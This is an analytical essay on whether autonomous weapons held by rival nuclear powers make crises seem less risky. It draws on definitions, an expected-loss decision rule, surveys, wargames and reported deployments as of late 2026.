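# Do autonomous weapons on both sides make crises between nuclear powers seem less risky?

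## Autonomous weapons, crises and nuclear thresholds

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. Navies and air-defence units have used limited versions for decades, mainly against incoming missiles. Several countries, including some nuclear-armed rivals, are now trying to build versions that travel, search and attack on their own. A government might expect to risk little by sending these machines into a confrontation, because they carry no crew. A rival with similar machines might reason the same way.

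Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, imagined one such confrontation. China announces an air defence identification zone, an area where it demands that foreign aircraft identify themselves, over contested islands in the South China Sea. The United States rejects the zone and flies patrols through it. One patrol consists of a crewed F-35 fighter and four autonomous escort aircraft. A Chinese drone begins to harry the patrol and comes so close that one escort's software registers an imminent danger to the F-35. The escort cannot fire because the F-35 is too near, so it rams the drone. Nobody dies, but each government accuses the other of recklessness and sends more uncrewed and autonomous patrols into the zone.

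The story raises two questions. Does mutual possession, where both sides of a rivalry field autonomous weapons, make force seem less risky to the people who decide whether to use it? If so, does that weaken restraint about using nuclear weapons? Leys expected crises of this kind to become more likely but less dangerous, but was reasoning from an invented case that is less clear-cut than it first looks. The case involves a pilot, whose safety is the reason for the ramming, and Leys doesn't specify whether the Chinese drone was autonomous or had an operator on the ground.

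### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition above follows Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012, and depends on whether a person has to pick the target before an attack. Other governments have not agreed to it. International forums have no common definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) treats the lack of a settled meaning as a serious gap in American policy too. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes extending the term to software that assigns targets to many drones at once, since the decision to strike may actually be made there.

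Specialists often classify weapons by the human's role in a "loop" of observing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, a person selects the target and the weapon carries out the attack. A "fire and forget" missile belongs in this category because it steers itself, but only towards a target a person chose. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody supervises the individual attack. Weapons in the last two categories are autonomous as defined here, because they attack without waiting for a person's approval.

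How useful a human supervisor is depends on how fast the weapon acts. The Phalanx, a gun that US Navy ships carry as a last defence against incoming missiles, can find and shoot at them automatically, because pausing for a crew member to approve each engagement might lose the ship. Leys argues that a human on the loop of such a system stops mattering once it acts faster than a person can react. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine Operational Realities from Ukraine’s Frontline* describes how, even where a person must approve every strike, that approval can become a formality when there are more targets than any operator can review.

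In automatic mode, the Phalanx strictly meets the definition of an autonomous weapon. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists it with the Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot air defences among weapons that already select and engage targets under defined conditions. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, prefer to call such defences automatic because they are stationary or mounted on a ship or trailer, fire at objects rather than people, and repeat pre-programmed actions within tight limits. The weapons that worry Altmann and Sauer would operate for long periods in open, changing surroundings and could attack vehicles with people inside. They admit that the boundary is blurry, since some defensive systems can already fire back at the source of incoming fire. The distinction is still useful for studying crises, because an autonomous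 aircraft on patrol can encounter opposing forces and end up in a fight, while a ship's gun that fires only at what flies towards the ship can do harm by mistake but cannot seek out targets.

A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. The name describes how the weapon flies, not who picks the target. Some send pictures to an operator, who chooses the target. Those of the Harpy class, which ARI also lists, can select targets without an operator.

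A remotely piloted drone, by contrast, has a human operator who decides what it attacks. Much of the evidence about how states react to uncrewed aircraft concerns drones of this kind. Remote piloting already takes the crew out of danger. Autonomy also removes the operator's decision, and with it the need for a radio link that an enemy can jam and the delay between a command and the machine's response. Findings about piloted drones should therefore apply fairly well to autonomous weapons on questions about who might die, but much less well on questions about who decided to shoot.

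### Crises, escalation and stability

A crisis is a confrontation in which governments see a heightened chance of war and must act without knowing each other's intentions, as in the standoff over Leys's air defence zone. Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, divides escalation into the usual three kinds.

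Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it, as when a government answers the loss of a patrol aircraft by bombing the airfield the attacker came from. It is inadvertent when a state acts intentionally but does not realise that it is crossing a line. For example, an air force might destroy a command post to disable conventional missiles, unaware that the same post controls nuclear ones, and the other side may conclude that a nuclear war has begun. Strategists call this mixing of nuclear and conventional forces entanglement. Escalation is accidental when nobody in authority intended the act. In another of Leys's scenarios, a Russian air-defence battery shoots down a Turkish military jet, and Moscow then says that the autonomous targeting system may have malfunctioned, which no outsider can check.

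The ramming over the South China Sea does not fit neatly into any of these. It looks accidental because no human ordered it, but the escort was protecting the pilot, as it was meant to. The additional patrols afterwards were clearly deliberate.

The nuclear threshold is the point at which a state would use nuclear weapons. It differs from country to country, and outsiders can only estimate it. China declares that it would use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack, while Russia and the United States reserve the option of using them first, including against some non-nuclear threats. SIPRI notes that a state that thinks its conventional forces are inferior may be more willing to use nuclear weapons to avoid losing a conventional war. Geographic proximity can both discourage nuclear use and add to the danger. India and Pakistan are neighbours, so either might hesitate to use a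 weapon whose fallout could drift home, but missiles cross between them so quickly that leaders who believed an attack was under way would have very little time to check.

The risk of nuclear use in a crisis depends heavily on whether a state has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Missile submarines hidden at sea are the standard example. Without such forces, a state that fears an attack has a reason to use its weapons before it loses them.

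Crisis stability is the degree to which neither side in a crisis has reason to strike first. If two countries keep all their bombers in the open on a few runways, whoever attacks first can destroy the other's fleet. Both know this, so both feel pressure to strike early even if both would rather have peace. Altmann and Sauer give a Cold War example, in which the superpowers built missiles that carried several warheads, each with its own target. Because one such missile could threaten several missiles still on the ground, the fear of a first strike grew, and so did the pressure to launch on warning, in the 10 to 30 minutes before enemy warheads arrived.

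Arms-race stability is the degree to which one side can buy and deploy weapons without provoking the other to match or exceed them. If one country builds missile defences, its rival adds warheads to get through them, and the first country then adds interceptors, arms-race stability is low even though neither is close to firing. Altmann and Sauer argue that arms-race instability and crisis instability can each worsen the other. The multiple-warhead missile came out of an arms race and made crises more dangerous, while fear of a first strike gave states a motive to put missiles on submarines. The growing patrols at the end of Leys's story are a small case of low arms-race stability, and they also put more machines within ramming distance of each other.

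Even if humans make every decision to launch nuclear weapons, the concern is that leaders might make that decision in a situation that conventional autonomous weapons had helped to create. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* records that the United States reaffirmed in May 2026 that it would keep a human in the loop for decisions on nuclear use. By SIPRI's count, just over half of the nuclear-armed states have made some explicit commitment to human control.

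### Three meanings of "low risk"

Officials who call an operation with uncrewed weapons low-risk may mean that few of their own people will die, that the adversary is unlikely to retaliate, or that the operation is unlikely to lead to nuclear use. A government can be right about one of these estimates and badly wrong about another.

The danger to one's own people is the easiest risk to judge, because a planner can count how many will be aboard. It falls close to zero when every vehicle in the operation is uncrewed, but not on a patrol like the one in Leys's scenario, where the machines fly beside a piloted aircraft.

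Whether a state retaliates depends on what it lost, what it thinks the attacker intended, and what its public demands. If an autonomous strike kills forty soldiers, the attacker loses no one, but the other side still has strong reason to hit back. If only machines are lost, there is some reason to expect a milder response. Leys compares the American outcry when Iran detained ten US Navy personnel in January 2016 with the muted public reaction when China seized a US Navy underwater drone that December. The contrast is suggestive, but the two incidents involved different adversaries, both are seen from the American side, and neither involved an autonomous attack. Cases in which states shot down each other's drones are a better test.

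The nuclear danger is harder to estimate than the other two dangers because no government chooses it in a single step. It depends on where the thresholds lie, what the weapons happen to hit, and how many encounters there are. It can grow while the other two shrink. For example, two rivals might raid each other every week with autonomous aircraft. The raids might come to seem routine because no pilots die and each reply is mild, but one could still destroy a radar that the defender needs to detect a nuclear attack.

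Strategists therefore distinguish perceived risk, meaning the losses and danger that decision-makers expect from an action, from the actual danger. Leaders can estimate their own casualties fairly easily, and they can mistake that estimate for the whole risk. When both sides have autonomous weapons, each side's confidence also depends partly on a guess that the other will respond mildly. That guess may be right. If clashes between machines leave no deaths to avenge, leaders on both sides may find it easier to stop, and their perception of low risk would then be accurate. Whether clashes would work this way is an empirical question.

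### What states field at the end of 2026

Drones are now common in war, but weapons that choose their own targets are much rarer, or at least much less well documented. It is hard to name two nuclear-armed rivals that both openly field autonomous weapons other than defensive systems like the Phalanx.

The United States has those defences. Senior officials have not confirmed whether the country has developed or is developing more ambitious lethal autonomous weapons, but US policy does not forbid them, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Pentagon set up a Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million, then asked for roughly $54 billion for it for fiscal year 2027, CSIS reports. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new military command for autonomous and robotic forces. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to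 firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives 1 October 2027 as the date by which the command should reach initial capability. Congress still has to authorise it, and humans choose the targets for much of what it would command.

Russia and Ukraine have gone furthest towards using autonomous weapons in combat, though only Russia has nuclear weapons. CSIS estimates that drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, but reports in the same paper that it typically takes three to six people to get one small drone onto one target. AI usually takes over part of that work. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) followed tests of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, which dozens of Ukrainian units use. A pilot flies it and selects the target, and an onboard computer then guides it over the last 500 metres, where jamming might otherwise cut the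 link. Its maker calls it autonomous, but it does not meet the definition used here because a person selects the target. This seems to be typical of Ukrainian systems. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* also found that they generally do not find, select and attack targets entirely on their own.

One reported exception comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. He has said that around mid-2024 ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their communications, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some with no human involved in the final decision. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the account and officially fields no such weapons. One developer's account is weak evidence, but officials would probably deny it even if it were true.

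Russia's main candidate for a fully autonomous weapon is a drone called the V2U. The CSIS paper is inconsistent about it, calling the V2U fully autonomous and saying that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems, but also saying that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has only come closest. The V2U can probably do much of the searching and attacking itself, but it is unclear how reliably it can carry out the whole sequence.

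China's capacity to build drones is easier to measure than how autonomous they are. It makes about 70 per cent of the world's commercial drones, according to a late-2025 report on drone swarms by The Cipher Brief. In 2024 it showed the Jiu Tian, an 11-ton uncrewed carrier aircraft that can reportedly release up to 100 smaller drones, but an air show reveals little about whether a person or a program will choose the targets. Chinese researchers have also flown dozens of drones through a bamboo forest without collisions, though not under fire. Experts in the Cipher Brief report doubted that any country yet had swarms able to adapt to a changing battlefield.

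There is even less evidence on India and Pakistan. SIPRI counts both among the nuclear-armed states investing in military AI, partly to make their systems more autonomous. Harici's *Pentagon warns China and Russia lead US in autonomous weapons development*, a second-hand account of reporting by The New York Times, also names India as an investor. Investing in such systems is not the same as deploying them, and it is uncertain how much of either country's arsenal could select a target without an operator.

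## Why force looks cheaper when no crew is at risk

The first reason uncrewed weapons can seem low-risk is domestic politics. A leader who sends pilots or soldiers into danger may have to answer for their deaths. Sending machines instead reduces that political risk, so the leader may use force more readily. Critics have said this about drones for years, and the worry now extends to autonomous weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, warned in August that carelessly handing lethal decisions to autonomous systems could lower the threshold for conflict.

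The argument depends on casualty aversion, meaning that the public dislikes military deaths enough to punish leaders for them. In *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, Walsh and Schulzke (2015) review considerable evidence for it, especially in democracies, but also some dissent. Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler found that Americans tolerate losses if they expect a mission to succeed. Charles Hyde, who calls casualty aversion a myth, still found strong evidence that American policymakers and senior officers believe the public will not tolerate deaths unless vital interests are at stake, and that belief is enough to make them cautious. Leaders who do not face competitive elections may feel less of this pressure.

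### A rule for deciding whether to act

A simplified rule makes the argument easier to examine. Suppose a leader uses force only if

B > C + qL

Here B is the benefit the leader expects from the operation, and C is the harm from casualties among the leader's own people, including the political damage. The leader puts the chance of serious escalation at q, and L is the loss if it happens, so the expected loss from escalation is qL.

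In an invented example, a leader is considering an air strike on a rival's radar station, with B = 10, C = 6, q = 0.1 and L = 60. The expected loss from escalation is 0.1 × 60 = 6. Adding 6 for casualties gives a total expected loss of 12, which is more than the benefit, so the leader holds back. If uncrewed aircraft can do the same job, C falls to 1, since a few people may still be in danger where the aircraft take off and land. The total is then 7, so the leader orders the strike, even though it is just as likely to cause escalation as before.

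Rearranged, the rule is that the leader acts whenever q is below (B − C)/L. Removing the crews raises this limit on acceptable danger from 4/60, or about 7 per cent, to 9/60, or 15 per cent.

The higher limit matters most when the leader has misjudged the danger. If the true chance of escalation is 0.2, the expected loss from the uncrewed strike is 1 + 12 = 13, and acting was a mistake. With crewed aircraft, the same misjudgement would have done no harm, because the leader would have held back anyway for fear of losing pilots.

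Some of the problem remains even when leaders estimate the risk correctly. If q really is 0.1, a leader expects a net gain of 3, by their own reckoning, from each uncrewed strike, and so has reason to make strikes they would not have made with crewed aircraft. Ten such strikes, each with an independent risk, carry about a 65 per cent chance of setting off at least one serious escalation.

The example holds q fixed, which may be wrong. A rival might retaliate less over a lost machine, and q might change again if the rival has the same weapons. The question here is only whether a lower C makes leaders more willing to start using force.

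### Moral hazard

Economists call it moral hazard when people take more risks because someone else will bear the consequences, as when a fully insured driver parks carelessly. John Kaag and Sarah Kreps, whose work Walsh and Schulzke summarise, apply the idea to remotely piloted drones. They argue that drones shield American citizens, politicians and soldiers from the risks of targeted killing, which makes war look like a low-risk way to settle disputes that might be settled peacefully. A president can appear strong on defence without having to account for soldiers' deaths. P. W. Singer likewise expected decisions about force to become routine policy, with little public debate.

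If no pilots are at risk, a leader is right to count that as a fall in C. Moral hazard is a separate problem, which arises because other harms remain and the leader may not bear them. People near the target may die. The leader's own country may suffer the retaliation, perhaps after the leader has left office with the credit for a successful strike. In terms of the rule, the leader's private L is smaller than the country's, which is smaller than the world's.

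Among the writers Walsh and Schulzke review, Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun speculated that drones might make major wars between states less likely and small ones more likely. Boyle also suggested that superpowers once too afraid of nuclear war to fight each other might find it easier to clash through drones, beginning with reconnaissance flights and small attacks. Zach Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu, however, argue that a lower barrier to force could be good. A government might stop a massacre abroad that it would never have risked its own soldiers to stop, and with no crew to protect, it could more easily hold its fire near civilians. Both writers accept that governments would use force more often, and their argument is about whether the extra uses would be justified.

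Real cases fit the argument but don't prove it. In *Remote Controlled Restraint*, a doctoral dissertation on drones and crises, Lin-Greenberg (2019) notes that Iranian drones entered Pakistani airspace several times in 2017. Iran had rarely entered it before, although it had hundreds of crewed aircraft capable of reconnaissance. The drones may have made Iran willing to spy on a nuclear-armed neighbour in a way it had previously thought too risky.

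A worse incident began in February 2018, when an armed Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israel. Israeli forces destroyed it and then bombed the base it had come from. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during the raid, and Israel struck Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus before Russia stepped in to calm things down. A paper in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, argues that Iran would have been very unlikely to send a crewed aircraft against Israel's air defences. That is plausible, but there is no Iranian testimony to support this inference about Iran's motives.

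The same paper also counts two incidents involving American drones as moral hazard: Iran's destruction of a Global Hawk in 2019 and a Russian fighter's collision with a Reaper in 2023. Those cases involve a different calculation. The Russian pilot was in the aircraft and in some danger, so C had not fallen for the Russians. The manoeuvre looked less risky because no American was aboard the Reaper, which may have lowered the Russians' estimate of q.

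### What surveys show

Walsh and Schulzke tested the premise on more than 3,000 Americans recruited online in early 2015. Each participant read a mock news story about a planned American attack in Yemen. The attack would use a remotely piloted drone, a piloted aircraft or ground troops, and it had one of four goals, such as fighting terrorists or punishing a state that threatened oil shipments. Roughly 300 people read each of the 12 versions. The drone stories stated that no American military personnel would be at risk.

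Readers of the drone stories expected the fewest casualties and were the most supportive of using force. Drones drew more support than ground troops for all four goals, and more than piloted aircraft for every goal except humanitarian intervention. But the differences were small, with the gap in support between drones and ground troops about the same size as the gap between men and women. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones could tip a closely divided public towards war but would not make an unpopular war popular. They thought the most dire predictions about drones and democracy were probably too strong.

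Lin-Greenberg's surveys used a scenario closer to an interstate crisis. A rival state has begun to develop chemical weapons and has threatened its neighbours with them. The United States plans to destroy the production site with special operations forces, crewed bombers or remotely piloted drones. In the first survey, 78 American officers and 303 members of the public said whether they would launch the attack. All read that the enemy had a 50 per cent chance of attacking the American force and that the mission had a moderate likelihood of success. In a second survey, 1,609 other members of the public said whether they approved of the plan. About half read that success was likely, and the rest read that it was unlikely.

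| Group and question | Ground forces | Crewed bombers | Remotely piloted drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 officers: would launch | 8% | 31% | 63% |
| 303 members of the public: would launch | 61% | 52% | 57% |
| 1,609 members of the public: approve, success unlikely | 16% | 20% | 40% |
| 1,609 members of the public: approve, success likely | 53% | 61% | 77% |

The officers were about twice as likely to launch with drones as with bombers, and nearly eight times as likely as with ground forces. But each group had only 25 to 27 people. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drone group runs from about 43 to 80 per cent, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

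The officers' written reasons suggest that crew safety was a major factor. A third of the drone group mentioned low risk to American forces, and nobody in the other two groups did. One Air Force major wrote that sending a drone would risk no loss of life, "at least until the enemy state responds". That officer had noticed both C and q. Others refused to launch even with drones, some because a failed attack might provoke the chemical strike it was meant to prevent.

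The results for the public are less consistent. In the smaller survey, the type of force made no statistically significant difference, and drones had slightly less support than ground troops. In the larger one, drones raised approval by about 24 percentage points over ground troops. Lin-Greenberg suspects the smaller survey's question was unrealistic, because nobody asks ordinary citizens whether to launch an attack, and many respondents may have just wanted something done about chemical weapons. That could be right, but it also means the effect on public opinion depends a good deal on how researchers ask.

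The chance of success affected approval more than the type of force did. Approval of a drone mission rose from 40 to 77 per cent when success was likely, and a ground mission likely to succeed was more popular than a drone mission likely to fail. A nuclear-armed rival with good air defences can make drones less likely to succeed, so B may fall along with C.

Neither study involved autonomous weapons, an enemy with its own drones, or any mention of nuclear retaliation. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a report on a cross-national survey experiment, points out that earlier experiments on autonomous weapons relied almost entirely on American respondents and often described the targets as terrorists, which may have inflated approval.

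### Officers and presidents

Lin-Greenberg also ran a wargame in 2017 with seven teams, made up mainly of military personnel. Each had to plan a reconnaissance flight along the border of a hostile fictional state that had threatened to fire on approaching aircraft. The teams could use the crewed MC-12, the remotely piloted MQ-1 Predator, or both. Both aircraft were unarmed and about equally good at gathering intelligence. Six teams sent only the Predator, and the seventh sent both aircraft.

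The discussions showed that losing a crew can cause a government problems beyond the loss of life. One participant did not want another "Gary Powers incident", referring to the American spy-plane pilot whom the Soviet Union captured in 1960. Two teams worried about the rescue missions that would follow the loss of a crewed aircraft. The game shows that planners prefer to risk a machine. It does not show that having one leads them to fly missions they would otherwise have cancelled, because every team had to send something.

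Altmann and Sauer make that stronger claim, saying that uncrewed systems have already increased the risk of force in situations where leaders would have hesitated to use crewed ones, and that wargaming has confirmed this. They cite *Game of Drones*, a 2016 report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. They don't say how many people played or give figures comparing crewed with uncrewed options, so the citation adds little to Lin-Greenberg's results.

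Researchers have had to study top leaders' decisions from the historical record. Macdonald and Schneider (2017), in *Presidential Risk Orientation and Force Employment Decisions*, studied George W. Bush and Barack Obama during the war in Afghanistan from 2001 to 2013. They estimated each president's willingness to take risks by scoring the verbs in his statements. In *How Will Trump Wage War?*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, they describe Obama as risk-averse and therefore reliant on drones, and Bush as readier to use crewed aircraft. Uncrewed strikes rose from around 50 under Bush to more than 500 under Obama.

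If Macdonald and Schneider are right, drones appeal most to cautious leaders. That fits the rule, because a fall in C matters most to a president who gives great weight to American casualties. But a comparison of two presidents can't separate the effect of temperament from that of other changes, such as the number of drones available. It also doesn't show how many of the 500 strikes replaced attacks by crewed aircraft and how many would not have happened without drones. CNAS (2018), a working paper on policymakers' views, hints that some would not have happened. Based on its author's recollection of debates among officials, it says that drones offered options where there had been none, or none so simple.

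Chavez and Gannon (2023) studied a much longer record, American military operations from 1989 to 2021. Operations relied more on high technology when the president was less popular. They argue that politically vulnerable presidents choose it to avoid losses and to better control how an operation looks. This supports the idea that leaders care about C for electoral reasons. However, their data include only operations that took place, so we cannot tell from them how many a president would have abandoned without the technology.

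### What autonomy adds

Long before autonomous weapons, cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones let governments strike without risking a crew. As Walsh and Schulzke point out, replacing a distant pilot with software cannot reduce expected casualties any further. Small drones are an exception, because their operators often work within reach of enemy fire. But in a crisis between nuclear powers, most of the fall in expected casualties has probably happened already, so if autonomy makes force more tempting, it will have to do so mainly in other ways.

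Money might still matter when no crew is at risk, because the machines are not always cheap. A Reaper costs around $30 million, half as much as a fighter jet, according to the Hoover Institution, and even basic air defences can bring it down. Autonomous weapons may be much cheaper. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots* describes a report from the research organisation RAND, which argues that AI-enabled robots could let a country field the larger force at a lower total cost. Militaries could store them for years, as they do missiles, and test them only occasionally.

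A low price alone is a weak reason to expect more fighting. Altmann and Sauer accept that cheap weapons are not necessarily used more often. They think the temptation to attack would come from low cost, no casualties, and swarms that are hard to defend against, a combination that would reward whoever attacks first. The swarms are essential to that argument because they raise B, the expected gain from attacking.

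RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation completed in 2023, presents a formal model that deals directly with autonomous weapons and also gives a large role to B. The model covers a confrontation between major powers over a third country. In it, autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving the chance of winning, reducing the economic cost of fighting, or increasing its political benefits, though none of these effects was certain and each was marginal. The dissertation also reports a test of Russian public opinion, in which robotic technology made no significant difference to support for a military intervention and moral arguments had the most influence. The Russian result is a useful check on the American surveys, though it concerns a single scenario.

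Autonomy could also make force look less attractive. Altmann and Sauer cite polling in which most Americans opposed autonomous weapons, 40 per cent of them "strongly", so a leader might face a political backlash for using one that a piloted drone would not provoke. Harvard's Belfer Center expects American leaders to limit their use of fully autonomous weapons if China blockades Taiwan, because of the risk of escalation and because nobody can see clearly how advanced AI models reach their decisions. Such leaders would estimate a higher q when a machine made the decision. This is a forecast, but it suggests that leaders would see autonomous weapons as riskier in the kind of confrontation where a belief in their low risk would matter most.

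### Cheaper strikes and major wars

A war that begins with machines may later involve soldiers. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an essay on uncrewed warfare, attributes the belief that machines will replace large armies to Western cultural bias, and argues that having fewer humans on the battlefield will not keep losses low in the next major war. A leader who accepts C = 1 for the opening strike should therefore include in L the soldiers who might die later, because assuming that machines will fight the whole war sets L too low.

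Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak of RAND assessed the broader idea of low-cost war as one of the six paths in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War* (2025). They reason that if AI greatly reduced the human and material costs of war, the barriers to aggression could appear lower. But they think this is unlikely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions and human oversight limit the risk further. *Militaries are going autonomous but will AI lead to new wars* quotes a July 2025 RAND study that went further, suggesting that AI might on balance strengthen international stability. The essay's own view is that such arguments need closer examination.

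The RAND researchers are probably right that cheap machines alone will not persuade a government to start a major war with a nuclear power. Their conclusion applies less clearly to small strikes, which a leader may not expect to lead to such a war. In the rule, deterrence depends on qL, and for a nuclear war L is enormous while q for any single strike is tiny. Suppose L is 6,000 instead of 60, and the leader puts q at one in a thousand. The expected loss is still 6, so an uncrewed strike with B = 10 and C = 1 still looks worthwhile. If the true chance is two in a thousand, C + qL is 13, which is more than B, and the strike is a mistake. A government in a crisis would probably lack the evidence to tell those two probabilities apart.

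## What changes when both sides have autonomous weapons

If only one government has uncrewed weapons, its rival may have to risk pilots or sailors to respond to them. If both have them, each can probe and retaliate with machines, so C in the rule B > C + qL falls for both. Each government's estimate of q, the chance of serious escalation, also depends on a guess about how the other will react to a clash that kills nobody.

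The argument that mutual possession makes force seem less risky has four steps:

1. Each side can bear to lose machines.
2. Each side believes that the other can bear it too.
3. Each side therefore expects a mild response when only machines are at stake.
4. Each side therefore probes more often.

A probe is a small move that tests how a rival will react, such as flying a patrol through disputed airspace or harassing the rival's aircraft. Because the steps don't depend on whether a person or a machine picks the target, they would also apply to two rivals with remotely piloted drones. With autonomous weapons, there is also doubt about whether anyone intended a clash.

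### How much a lost machine matters

Governments can plausibly bear to lose autonomous weapons because destroyed ones "do not have grieving families", as Leys puts it. But a government may still care about losing a machine that carries secret sensors or is one of the few aircraft watching a rival's missile bases.

A country that relies heavily on autonomous weapons may be less able to tolerate losing them than one that owns only a few. A navy that has replaced most of its patrol ships with uncrewed boats can accept the loss of one, but losing thirty in an afternoon could leave a coast unguarded. Altmann and Sauer describe a crisis in which two swarms operate so close together that each may have to attack at once or risk destruction. A commander in that position would care a great deal about losing the swarm, even if each drone in it were disposable.

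### What each side believes about the other

A government knows roughly how much it minds losing a drone, but it has to infer how much its rival minds and guess what purpose the rival sees behind the loss. Suppose a Chinese aircraft rams an American drone over a disputed reef. Leaders in both countries may consider the drone trivial, but the Americans may still respond if they see the ramming as a test of whether they will defend their patrols.

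Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, argues that the United States and China lack the shared understanding that would prevent such misreadings. The Cold War superpowers also built destabilising weapons, but in Sacks's account they both understood the framework of deterrence. The United States and China have no established norms for signalling with autonomous weapons.

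American and Chinese strategists also think about deterrence differently. American military leaders treat it as the goal of a defender's strategy and separate it from compellence, or forcing a rival to do something. Chinese scholars tend to combine the two and see deterrence as a step towards larger political aims. Some Chinese military writers have discussed using limited force as a deterrent, to show a rival what China can do. A Chinese commander might therefore destroy a few American drones as a warning to prevent a war, and an American commander might take the attack as the start of one. According to Sacks, Chinese writers have not worked out which deterrent actions an adversary would see as escalation. But Sacks relies on published doctrine and scholarship, which leaders may not follow in a crisis.

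Both countries hide what their autonomous weapons can do, which makes it harder to tell whether a deployment is for attack or defence. Sacks connects this to the political scientist Robert Jervis, who called a world "doubly dangerous" if states cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones and attacking has the advantage. In such a world, a group of autonomous weapons near the border might be a routine patrol or the first wave of an attack, and a defender who suspects an attack has little reason to respond mildly.

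Written rules could give both sides some common expectations, but the existing ones fit uncrewed craft badly. In 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American Reaper drone and flew in front of it. These manoeuvres would have broken the US–Russian Incidents at Sea agreement if the Reaper had carried a crew (CNAS, 2024). Other agreements apply only to crewed craft or require precautions that an uncrewed vessel cannot take, such as keeping a lookout around the clock, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024). A pilot might take the absence of a rule as permission to harass a drone, while the drone's owner might still regard the harassment as an attack on its forces.

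RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) also offers some evidence that replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker security commitment. The researchers drew this conclusion from a wargame with AI and autonomous systems. If they are right, attacking even cheap machines could seem like a challenge to that commitment.

Rivals might still learn from experience what to expect. If they lose a dozen drones over several years and neither side retaliates, each government will know that the other tolerates such losses, and will know that the other knows it. Lin-Greenberg's research found milder retaliation for the loss of remotely piloted drones than for the loss of crewed aircraft, which suggests that such a pattern could develop. But it would take time, and it might not carry over to a new kind of weapon or a more serious crisis. For now, the belief that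 a rival will tolerate these losses is probably the weakest part of the argument.

### Why a bearable loss may not bring a mild reply

Leys argues that after a clash between machines, a government that wants to avoid a fight can accept the explanation that a weapon malfunctioned: "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb." But Leys also recognises that leaders may hold the weapon's owner responsible anyway, and may retaliate to protect their credibility. The excuse would presumably become less convincing each time a government used it.

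A mild reply may also fail to stop the probes. After shooting down the Iranian drone in February 2018, Israel bombed the drone's base because, according to The Forge, Israeli leaders decided that destroying the drone was not enough to deter similar flights. Only one side used a drone in that incident, and it was remotely piloted, but the reasoning would apply at least as well to autonomous weapons. If Iran could easily bear to lose drones, shooting them down would not persuade it to stop sending them, and Israel would have to hit something Iran valued more.

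This is a serious problem for the four-step argument. As each side becomes more certain that the other can tolerate losing machines, both can achieve less by destroying them. A government that wants to stop the probes may instead attack a runway, a radar or a command post, where people are usually present.

Mutual possession also lowers the expected loss from retaliating. Suppose a government values retaliation at 5, because it might discourage future probes, and puts the expected loss from escalation at 3. If sending pilots adds an expected loss of 4, the total is 7 and the government lets the incident pass. If it can send machines with an expected loss of 0.5, the total is 3.5 and it retaliates. A rival used to getting away with probes would be wrong to expect the same restraint.

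The retaliation might do less damage to relations, however. Israel widened its attack in 2018 after losing a crewed F-16. If it had lost an uncrewed aircraft instead, it might have stopped after the first strike. So if both sides have autonomous weapons, they could retaliate more often but find each exchange easier to end.

### Who would probe more

Leys expects governments to fly autonomous patrols where they would not have sent pilots. Johnson (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, expects the weaker side to be most tempted to use autonomous weapons. Johnson argues that states will see these weapons as "relatively low-risk" and cheap. The rules of engagement, which tell forces when they may fire, would be ambiguous, and no strong legal framework or norms would restrain the weapons' use. A weaker country could therefore use them to wear down a stronger rival's deterrence and resolve.

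A country that could not win a naval battle might still send small autonomous boats towards a rival's warships every week. The rival would have to tolerate the boats or shoot at them, with no agreed limit on how close they could come. Johnson suggests that China could use aerial and naval drones to obstruct US patrols in the South China Sea, and expects accidents to become more likely in close encounters there if China also adds autonomy to its missiles.

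This is a reasonable forecast, but Johnson offers no surveys, interviews or wargames to show that leaders see autonomous weapons as low-risk. Ambiguous rules could also deter a weaker country from using these weapons, because its leaders would not know which approach might draw fire and would have more to lose if a clash grew into a war.

Probing could also become less useful when the rival has its own autonomous weapons. A cheap drone can force a defender without drones to send up a fighter, which uses fuel, flying hours and the pilot's time. If the defender can send another cheap drone instead, the intruder gains much less. In the rule, B falls along with C, so the number of probes might not rise.

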